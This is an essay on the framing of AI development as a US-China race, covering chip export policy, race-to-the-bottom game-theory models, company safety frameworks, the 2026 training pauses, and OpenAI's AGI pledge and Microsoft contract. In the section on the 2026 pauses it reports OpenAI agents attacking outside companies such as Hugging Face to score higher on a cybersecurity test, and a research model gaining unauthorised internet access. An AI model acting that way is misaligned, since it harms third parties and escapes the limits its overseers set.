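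In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposes a "diffusion marathon" in place of the sprint to AGI. He argues that the country that gains most from AI will be the one that spreads it most widely through its economy, over decades. Jackson (2026), in another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, would measure success in the marathon by net benefits, so that accidents and misuse count against a country. A government that accepted this would see spending on accident prevention as part of competing.

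Ding has studied more than ten earlier technologies that spread across whole economies. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and it changed them mostly through communications, transport and logistics, not dramatic new weapons. Ding also doubts that China spreads technology well, because Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

The main weakness of Ding's argument is that none of the earlier technologies could help to invent its own successor. Ding answers this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* with an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday clearing up poor AI-written work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising AI. Ding reasons that whole economies and armies would need far longer to adjust. They surely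 would, but this argument, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, is much weaker when applied to an AI company.

### What the choice of race does to chip policy

People have used the goal of winning the AI race to justify both selling advanced chips abroad and refusing to sell them. The Biden administration began restricting advanced chip exports to China in October 2022, partly because some officials feared that China would reach AGI first. In May 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Sacks meant a contest over whose technology the world uses. That December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

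The case for controls is strong if the race is a sprint. In a May 2026 paper about the year 2028, Anthropic argues that enforcing chip controls more strictly and cracking down on distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If AI research were speeding up sharply, a lead that long would be much more valuable than the present lead of four to nine months.

If the race is a marathon, the same controls could do more harm than good. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese developers in the near term but have also pushed China to build its own supply chain. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese-made chips had nearly 41%. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to change national power, the controls' long-term drawbacks matter more and their benefits shrink.

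Someone can support controls without thinking a short race is likely. Suppose controls bring a benefit of 4 if AI decides the balance of power within a few years, and a harm of 1 if it takes much longer. They are worth having if the chance of the short race is above 20%, because at 20% the expected benefit (0.2 × 4) equals the expected harm (0.8 × 1). If the benefit and harm were equal, the chance would need to exceed 50%. The disagreement between Anthropic's paper and Ding's reply is mostly about dates, and it would be more useful if both sides stated these numbers.

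Broader policy depends just as heavily on which race a country chooses to run. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, writes that if the sprinters are right, the United States should go all-out for AGI, and if the sceptics are right, it should do "virtually the opposite" and avoid building too much. An official cannot choose between these policies using only a slogan about winning.

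### Are the companies on one track?

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) separates the race between the two superpowers from the one between a few companies. The idea of a single race fits the companies better. They compete for the same researchers and chips and sell similar products, so customers can compare their models directly. But their stated goals differ.

OpenAI still has AGI in its charter and is trying to automate AI research. Anthropic usually avoids the term AGI, and in its 2026 paper it writes instead of a "country of geniuses in a data center", which is a more demanding goal than AGI by most definitions, since few people are geniuses. Both companies expect AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic explicitly links this to the rivalry between countries. Google DeepMind has kept AGI as a goal, under its own, less demanding definition.

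Meta and Microsoft both talk about superintelligence, though neither means quite what Bostrom meant. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work. Four months later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced work on "humanist superintelligence", which would have limited autonomy and focus on particular problems such as medicine. He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI. These statements are partly advertising, and companies can change them more easily than they can change their research. But a superhuman diagnostic tool under a doctor's control would not automatically become a general system that designs its own successors, even though companies call both "superintelligence".

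DeepSeek is the main Chinese exception to Chan's account. According to a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek put AGI ahead of profit. Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that speech recognition produced the transcript, AI tidied it up, and some names and figures may be wrong.

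According to the transcript, Liang sees AGI as a series of stages. DeepSeek has already taught its models to reason step by step and is now working on agents. Next it wants models that keep learning from experience, then models that improve themselves, and finally robots. In now Finance's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*, Liang says today's AI needs to be given the whole context of a task, which limits how much human work it can replace, and describes the later transition to AI that speeds up AI research as gradual.

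This ladder is much closer to OpenAI's plans than to those of the Chinese scientists who think AGI needs a body. DeepSeek and OpenAI seem to be on the same track, while Chinese researchers disagree about which track leads to AGI. Yet Liang expects to keep releasing DeepSeek's best models for anyone to download, as The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit, likely to keep top models* (2026) reports. A company that expected the first to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage would have good reason to stop releasing its best models before it took the lead. DeepSeek is not close to taking the lead. According to the transcript, its computing power is equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's advanced H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders have.

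### How the single race reached Washington

Transformer traces American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon found the fear useful. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Makers of military software used the same argument to ask for more defence spending.

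In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the idea also spread among Biden's officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Transformer reports that a group of technology leaders, foundations and research organisations, including RAND and CSET, seems to have shaped the administration's thinking. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, had funded both RAND and CSET. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder.

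These people were not united. RAND later published Ding's case against the sprint, and Schmidt has since argued that AGI is distracting American companies from practical uses of AI.

The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed the goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Companies adapted easily. When the administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules. Sam Altman had made a similar argument in 2017, when he told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

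The companies' commercial motives are a good reason to check their claims about China, but they don't make those claims false. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe them. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that in the United States the race is partly an after-the-fact justification for policy. But he also thinks it is "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it has political and economic force of its own.

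NIPP (2026), a national security think tank, argues that the United States and China are competing over how to organise the world, and that AI is a means to the power to do so. On this view, China can be a dangerous rival without having AGI as a goal. This defence of the race view is plausible, and better than insisting that China is already sprinting to AGI. But it no longer implies a single finish line, because power over the world order could also come from factories, standards or cheap models.

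Aschenbrenner's version of the race keeps a shared goal by predicting that the Chinese Communist Party will recognise the importance of AGI later. Evidence that China isn't racing now does not refute this, and governments can change priorities faster than they can build data centres. But the prediction is testable. If Beijing were joining the race, it would probably start concentrating the country's computing power in a few projects and drop its limits on importing American chips, and DeepSeek might stop giving its best models away.

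## Does talk of a race make developers less careful?

American developers could cut corners to win a race to AGI that China isn't running, because they only have to believe they are in one. Competition might make a developer less careful for three reasons, which people often confuse.

Three things can push a developer to be less careful. The first is real rivalry. A company that sells a similar product will take customers from anyone who is late, and would do so even if nobody had ever heard of AGI. The second is the belief that rivals are close behind, whether or not they are. The third is the belief that whoever arrives first will win a prize that nobody can take back. The race frame encourages both beliefs, but it doesn't create the rivalry.

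A company that skips a week of testing to beat a competitor's launch could be responding to real rivalry, a mistaken belief about how close its rivals are, or a belief that there is a single prize. These reasons look alike from outside but need different remedies. Common safety rules can soften real rivalry, and better information can correct a mistaken belief about rivals' progress. Addressing the belief in a single prize requires showing that the prize doesn't exist or finding a way to share it.

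### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum called μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

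The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the losers never finish their AIs. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

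Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going slightly below s − Δ. The second team then has two options:

- overtake, which is worth about s − Δ
- let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e)

A rival does at least as well by letting the leader win when s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

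If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.6, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the chance would be 70%. If the enmity were 0.3 or less, the leader could be completely safe, because the second team would rather see a rival succeed than take the risk of overtaking it.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when capabilities are random. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2, so the most a team can gain from luck and skill is twice what it can gain from dropping every precaution.

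| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information all make a disaster more likely in this model. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut back on safety, but it can't react to a close race it doesn't know about. However, extra teams reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.

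The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It has one finish line, each team makes one decision, and any team willing to go slower can be completely safe. It also assumes that the first AI will be transformative, so we can use it to work out what would follow from a winner-take-all prize, but not to establish whether there is one.

### Where the beliefs come in

The model is useful here because it represents the three causes separately. The number of teams and their true capabilities represent real rivalry. The leader's estimate of Δ represents the belief that rivals are close. The belief in a single prize is part of e, since a team that expects the winner to take everything will see losing as nearly as bad as a disaster.

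Armstrong and colleagues assume that any information a team has is correct. Suppose instead that the leader underestimates its lead. With a true lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, it would choose a safety level of 0.8 if it knew its position. If it wrongly thinks its lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 20% to 80% even though the rival has done nothing.

A leader that overestimates its lead is less dangerous than one that exaggerates how close its rival is. If the true lead is 0.1 and the leader thinks it is 0.4, it will choose a safety level of 0.8, and a well-informed follower will overtake it with a level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30%, compared with 80% if the leader had known its true lead. This won't reassure anyone who thinks the rival's victory would itself be the catastrophe, as Aschenbrenner more or less does about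 China.

The enmity in the formula is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake. When the president of the leading country tells the UN that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", he gives his rivals a reason to fear losing. If his country's lead were 0.3 and the speech raised the follower's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the level of safety his country could maintain without being overtaken would fall from 0.75 to about 0.38. Real speeches surely have smaller effects, but the direction seems right.

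Sharing the prize, by contrast, can make developers more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to this model a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. A version in which the winner gives part of the prize directly to the loser shows why this could help. With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 and no sharing, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3. If the loser is guaranteed 25% of the prize, overtaking becomes less attractive and that level rises to 0.45. At 40%, it rises to 0.9.

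The follower has to believe that the leader will share the prize, and the prize has to be divisible. Companies can share profits, and have done so in many industries, but a decisive strategic advantage is much harder to share because nobody could hold the winner to its promises. Belief in a military prize is therefore more dangerous than belief in a commercial one, even if both prizes are equally large.

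### What other models change

Only part of the temptation to take risks comes from wanting to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into three parts. The first is impatience, since benefits that come sooner are worth more. The second is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a disaster. The third is the contest itself. Even if nobody believed in a winner-take-all prize, developers would still take more risk than the public would want, because other people would bear the rest of the harm.

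*To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that taking safety precautions directly reduces a participant's payoff, while participants who skip them avoid that loss and move faster. But in that model only the careless participant suffers if something goes wrong, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster ruins everyone. The assumption of personal risk is reasonable for a company that would lose customers after a data breach, but much less so for loss of control over a very capable AI. Developers have less reason to be careful when the rest of the world shares the damage.

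Secrecy also has a different effect in the newer models than in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, where the danger is lower when teams know less about each other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hit both. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

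Both results can be right because they apply to different situations. If each team makes a single decision and nobody can make an agreement, knowing that a rival is close only tempts people to cut corners. If firms are trying to hold each other to a slower pace over months or years, each needs to know that the others aren't secretly speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Developers in 2026 look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since they interact repeatedly and several say they want to coordinate. For them, accurate information about rivals is probably worth the risk. But public leaderboards show how close a rival is and nothing about its safety, so they may tempt developers to cut corners without reassuring them much.

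### Do real people behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified AI race in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Differences in players' risk preferences alone didn't explain the pattern.

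This fits the models, in which the trailing team determines how much care the leader can take. It also suggests that believing one is behind may matter as much as being behind, since players can react only to the position they think they are in. But everyone in the experiment was in a race. It compares players in different positions and doesn't compare people who have heard race talk with people who haven't, so it is evidence about rivalry and only indirectly about the frame. Position may also be partly a result of earlier choices. A player who falls behind after playing safe against a reckless opponent may be reacting to the opponent's recklessness as well as to being behind.

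*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a survey experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of words. The researchers told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning, according to leading analysts. One group then read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. A second group read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking, and a control group read no article. Everyone then rated two policies, more military investment in AI and more cooperation with China.

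The nationalist article and Hawking's appeal made little difference, but the warning that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. People's answers about the two policies had a correlation of only −0.05, so most had no firm sense that they were choosing between them.

The experiment can't rule out an effect from race talk, because even the control group had read a sentence saying that a race was beginning. If that sentence had already made everyone more competitive, the nationalist article would have added little, and the experiment would have missed the effect. It did find that describing the dangers of a race can make people less keen to run one. About 52% of Americans in the same survey rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, against 46% for American research, so many of them already believed the United States had a close rival.

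American voters seem fairly unmoved by the fear of losing the race. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters. When asked directly about the trade-off, voters consistently preferred safety rules even if the country might lose its lead as a result. The poll can't show what the same people would have said without years of hearing about a race, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with a rule in a survey.

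Neither study sampled developers or officials, the people who matter most here. A clean test would give experienced AI researchers the same decision, such as whether to release a model after a worrying test result, and vary only the description of the competition. One group would read that a competitor was about to launch, a second that the competitor was close to AGI, and a third that the first to reach AGI would win permanently. Comparing the first group with the other two would give an estimate of how much the frame adds to the effect of ordinary competition.

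### From rhetoric to rules

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned early on that the story of a race could be dangerous in its own right, separately from any actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and about a greater risk of conflict. They didn't treat the story as pure invention. Research groups really were competing for a small pool of talent, and China had just announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. (ÓhÉigeartaigh later co-wrote the article arguing that China did not seem to be racing towards AGI.)

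Since then, politicians have used the race story mostly as feared, at least on governance. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", rather than adopt European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that officials and AI companies strategically use the language of national security to get it. Talk of a race can therefore reduce care in a second way, by persuading lawmakers not to regulate developers, even if the developers themselves don't believe it.

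But people who use an argument strategically may not be acting because of it. A senator who dislikes regulation in general would probably oppose AI regulation even without the argument about China, and would find another argument to use. So the race frame's real effect is on people who are undecided, and the Senate's removal of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws suggests that it hasn't persuaded all of them.

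The Cold War offers a clearer example of a false belief about a rival. In the late 1950s American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" that would soon leave the Soviet Union far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was comfortably ahead. Kennedy's government still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Although the two countries were real rivals throughout, the Soviet lead was imaginary, and belief in it helped create a large American lead. Historians often cite that American lead as one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

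Rhetoric is harder to blame in the case of the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. Late in 1944 Allied intelligence found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for reasons of conscience. Belief in a close rival had started the work, but by then the project had staff, money and momentum, and it continued after that belief was corrected.

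Both cases show that a mistaken belief can speed up a programme and that the correction may come too late. They aren't direct evidence about carelessness, such as whether American engineers skipped safety checks because they believed in a missile gap.

### Rules that loosen when a rival moves first

AI companies have written the logic of these models into their own safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its AI systems need. OpenAI says there that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

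Fortune (2025) reported that this line became one of the main targets of criticism. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would also press the US government to regulate.

The provisions look like the race to the bottom that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. OpenAI's last condition should keep standards from falling indefinitely. If every developer had to stay more protective than the careless one, their standards could fall towards that developer's but not below, and they would have no reason to keep undercutting each other. The least careful company would then set the minimum standard for the industry.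 That might be tolerable with two companies, but with ten the least careful is likely to be quite careless.

The reasoning about added risk also works better for some dangers than others. If a rival has released a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second such model adds little risk, since anyone who wants the recipe can already get it. But a rival's recklessness doesn't excuse a company that risks losing control of its own system, because each such company adds substantially to the total risk. If two companies each run an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

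None of this depends on AGI. A rival's release of a high-risk system triggers the OpenAI provision. Outsiders can see a release, so the provision responds more to real rivalry than to the frame. Anthropic's 2024 wording covered rivals who were on track to pass a threshold as well as those who already had, and it is easier to misjudge what a rival is about to do than what it has done.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again by August 2026, after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattack. Constantin also reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. That is a lot when chips are scarce, and a rival that skips such monitoring can use the chips for research. OpenAI chose to add the monitoring even though it was in the middle of a race.

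### The pauses of 2026

Several developers stopped voluntarily in 2026, so belief in the race does not override every other consideration. The first shock came when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

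*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories write that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They don't say how much of that pressure comes from customers and how much from the idea that the winner takes all, and they probably couldn't.

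OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was short, but it covered the company's most valuable work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, sets out the company's controls.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic CEO reveals training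 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using any frontier-advancing model in research on making later models more capable.

Anthropic seems to have given up little by delaying pretraining for six weeks, because its research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every fifteen of delay. He thinks this is slightly too low. Stopping all work for six weeks would have given up much more. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival's would grow by about 30% in that time.

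The 14-day wait sounds smaller but would have a larger effect because it applies to each new model. If Anthropic's experiment became a rule throughout the acceleration, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their estimate uses the AI Futures Project's own model of the acceleration, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one on hold.

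These delays are small next to what Amodei wants. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that the announcement was worth having anyway. Both points seem fair. The delay is evidence that a leading company is willing to be seen slowing down, but it is weaker evidence that the company has slowed down much.

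The pauses show that the pressure to race has limits, but not how strong it is, because nobody knows how long the companies would have stopped if they hadn't believed in a race. The companies' own explanations are consistent with a large effect. OpenAI describes its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a company which holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of its proposal for common standards. Anthropic has said that any general pause would need the other leading companies to join and credible proof that they had slowed, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports. The same article quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts the call is genuine and thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".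 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good start but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Ordinary competition could explain most of this. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose customers by stopping alone, even if there were no lasting prize for finishing first. The frame's influence is clearer in what the companies refuse to consider. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping altogether, and the first of his three reasons is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This reason rests on the claim that whoever arrives first gains something important, rather than on a worry about market share. His other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, so he might reject a stop even without the race. Lifland's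 group also fears China, but they would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if that failed, as slowly as they could without losing.

### A race to the top

Amodei also hopes that competition can spread responsible practices. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts such a practice, good researchers choose that company because of it, and rivals copy the practice to win them back. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

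If this works, rivalry can make developers more careful, which none of the simple models allow for. In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety only slows a team down. If safety also attracted talent or customers, a team could gain from it, and the race would be less dangerous at any level of enmity. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and the strategy probably works best for practices that rivals can copy with little sacrifice. A company can publish a risk report to please recruits, but it will be more reluctant to give up six months of progress for them.

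Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the strategy not worthwhile, because a company that races to superintelligence to set an example leads others to race too, and the example it sets is still woefully inadequate. He adds that Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. If so, the safety benefit doesn't require winning, and a developer that says it must stay ahead for safety's sake needs another reason.

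The further reason is usually that somebody worse would win instead. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post gives an example. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet, because it would lower the chance of a good outcome by up to 20 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, and it applies even to an unselfish developer.

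But the competitor may have made the same calculation in its own favor. If each company thinks it would succeed 80% of the time and the other only 60%, both will keep going, and at least one of them is wrong. Better information about how far ahead either company is would not resolve this disagreement. They would need a trusted outsider to compare how careful they are. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants every frontier company to accept, who would have nearly the same access as employees, could do this.

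## What happened when pledges, contracts and laws were tied to AGI?

In 2018, three years before some of its former employees founded Anthropic, OpenAI published a charter with another answer for developers who each think they are the safer one. The charter, which also contains OpenAI's definition of AGI, commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

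In its pledge, OpenAI used the race frame to support cooperation. It assumed that AGI was a recognisable point and that developers were in a single race, and concluded that the second team should join the first. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader can take every precaution if no runner-up is willing to overtake it, so a credible promise to step aside would have been valuable.

### A promise to step aside

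OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to agreements with whichever project qualified.

A forecast of AGI is a better trigger than its arrival in one respect, because help that starts after AGI exists comes too late to slow the race. But nobody can check a forecast in time. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one gives a rival a 2% chance of reaching AGI in any given month while the other gives it 4%. Over two years, those chances come to about 38% and 62%. OpenAI would have to stop competing if it believed the second person but not if it believed the first, and it's hard to imagine evidence that would settle who was right.

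OpenAI was also the only judge of how close a rival was to AGI and whether the rival's values and safety work were good enough. It would have lost much of its business by deciding that a rival qualified, and nobody outside the company could appeal a refusal.

In March 2026 critics argued that OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival had already been triggered. For them to be right, a careful rival had to be ahead of OpenAI and more likely than not to build AGI by early 2028. Anthropic was the obvious candidate. The timing was plausible, since many people in the industry thought AGI could come that soon. The critics had a weaker case that a rival was ahead, because the leading companies were so close that OpenAI might have had to start assisting one it would otherwise have overtaken by the summer. A pledge to help the leader works best when one project is clearly in front, which is how people in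 2018 tended to imagine the end of the race.

OpenAI didn't step aside. The next month it published a new set of principles, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in them. In the new principles, OpenAI acknowledges that it has become "a much larger force in the world" and promises to be open about changes to its principles. It also expects that it may have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This leaves some room for a joint pause but doesn't specify what would trigger one.

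AGI is less prominent in the new document. OpenAI writes there of society coming to terms with "each successive level of AI capability", which suggests a series of steps more than a single endpoint. Earlier that month Sam Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was for nobody to have the ring. He was blaming some of the industry's behaviour on the belief in a single prize, which is striking from the head of OpenAI. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) is more sceptical and suggests that the stand against concentrated power could be a response to political pressure.

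The charter, however, was still on OpenAI's website in mid-August 2026, with the pledge and its trigger intact. Anyone who wants to hold the company to the pledge can quote the charter, but OpenAI can point to a newer document that leaves the pledge out. The pledge probably no longer has any practical effect, and OpenAI has had little need to say so because no outsider ever had the right to enforce it.

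### The AGI clause

OpenAI's other commitment about AGI was in a contract, so somebody could sue over it. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that "pre-AGI" mattered because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void if OpenAI achieved AGI.

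OpenAI could declare on its own that it had built AGI, and it stood to gain from doing so, because it would regain control of its most valuable technology. Microsoft had a strong incentive to insist that OpenAI had not yet built AGI. The charter's definition would not have helped a judge much, because no laboratory test can show whether a model meets it.

OpenAI and Microsoft later adopted a definition of AGI that was easier to measure. According to documents that leaked in December 2024, they had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This makes sense as an investment term, because the investors would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them in full. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the original bargain ending with OpenAI paying its investors their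 capped return and parting ways with them.

Even this definition left room for argument, because somebody would have had to forecast whether OpenAI was able to earn $100 billion, rather than count money already earned. But it shifted the advantage to Microsoft, since OpenAI could no longer free itself just by announcing that a model was clever enough.

In October 2025 the terms changed again. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a for-profit company, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could have lost up to $10 billion if it had not completed the restructuring by New Year's Eve. This gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position. Under the new agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*.

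OpenAI (2025) set out what would depend on the panel's answer. A yes would end three of Microsoft's privileges:

- its share of OpenAI's revenue
- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to selling access to the models through its cloud
- its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would in any case end by 2030

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Both companies therefore had much less to gain or lose from a declaration of AGI than under the 2019 terms, though OpenAI still gained from a declaration and Microsoft from a denial. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, but this would have offset only part of its lost income. For each dollar of revenue share that ended, its shares would have gained very roughly 27 cents in value.

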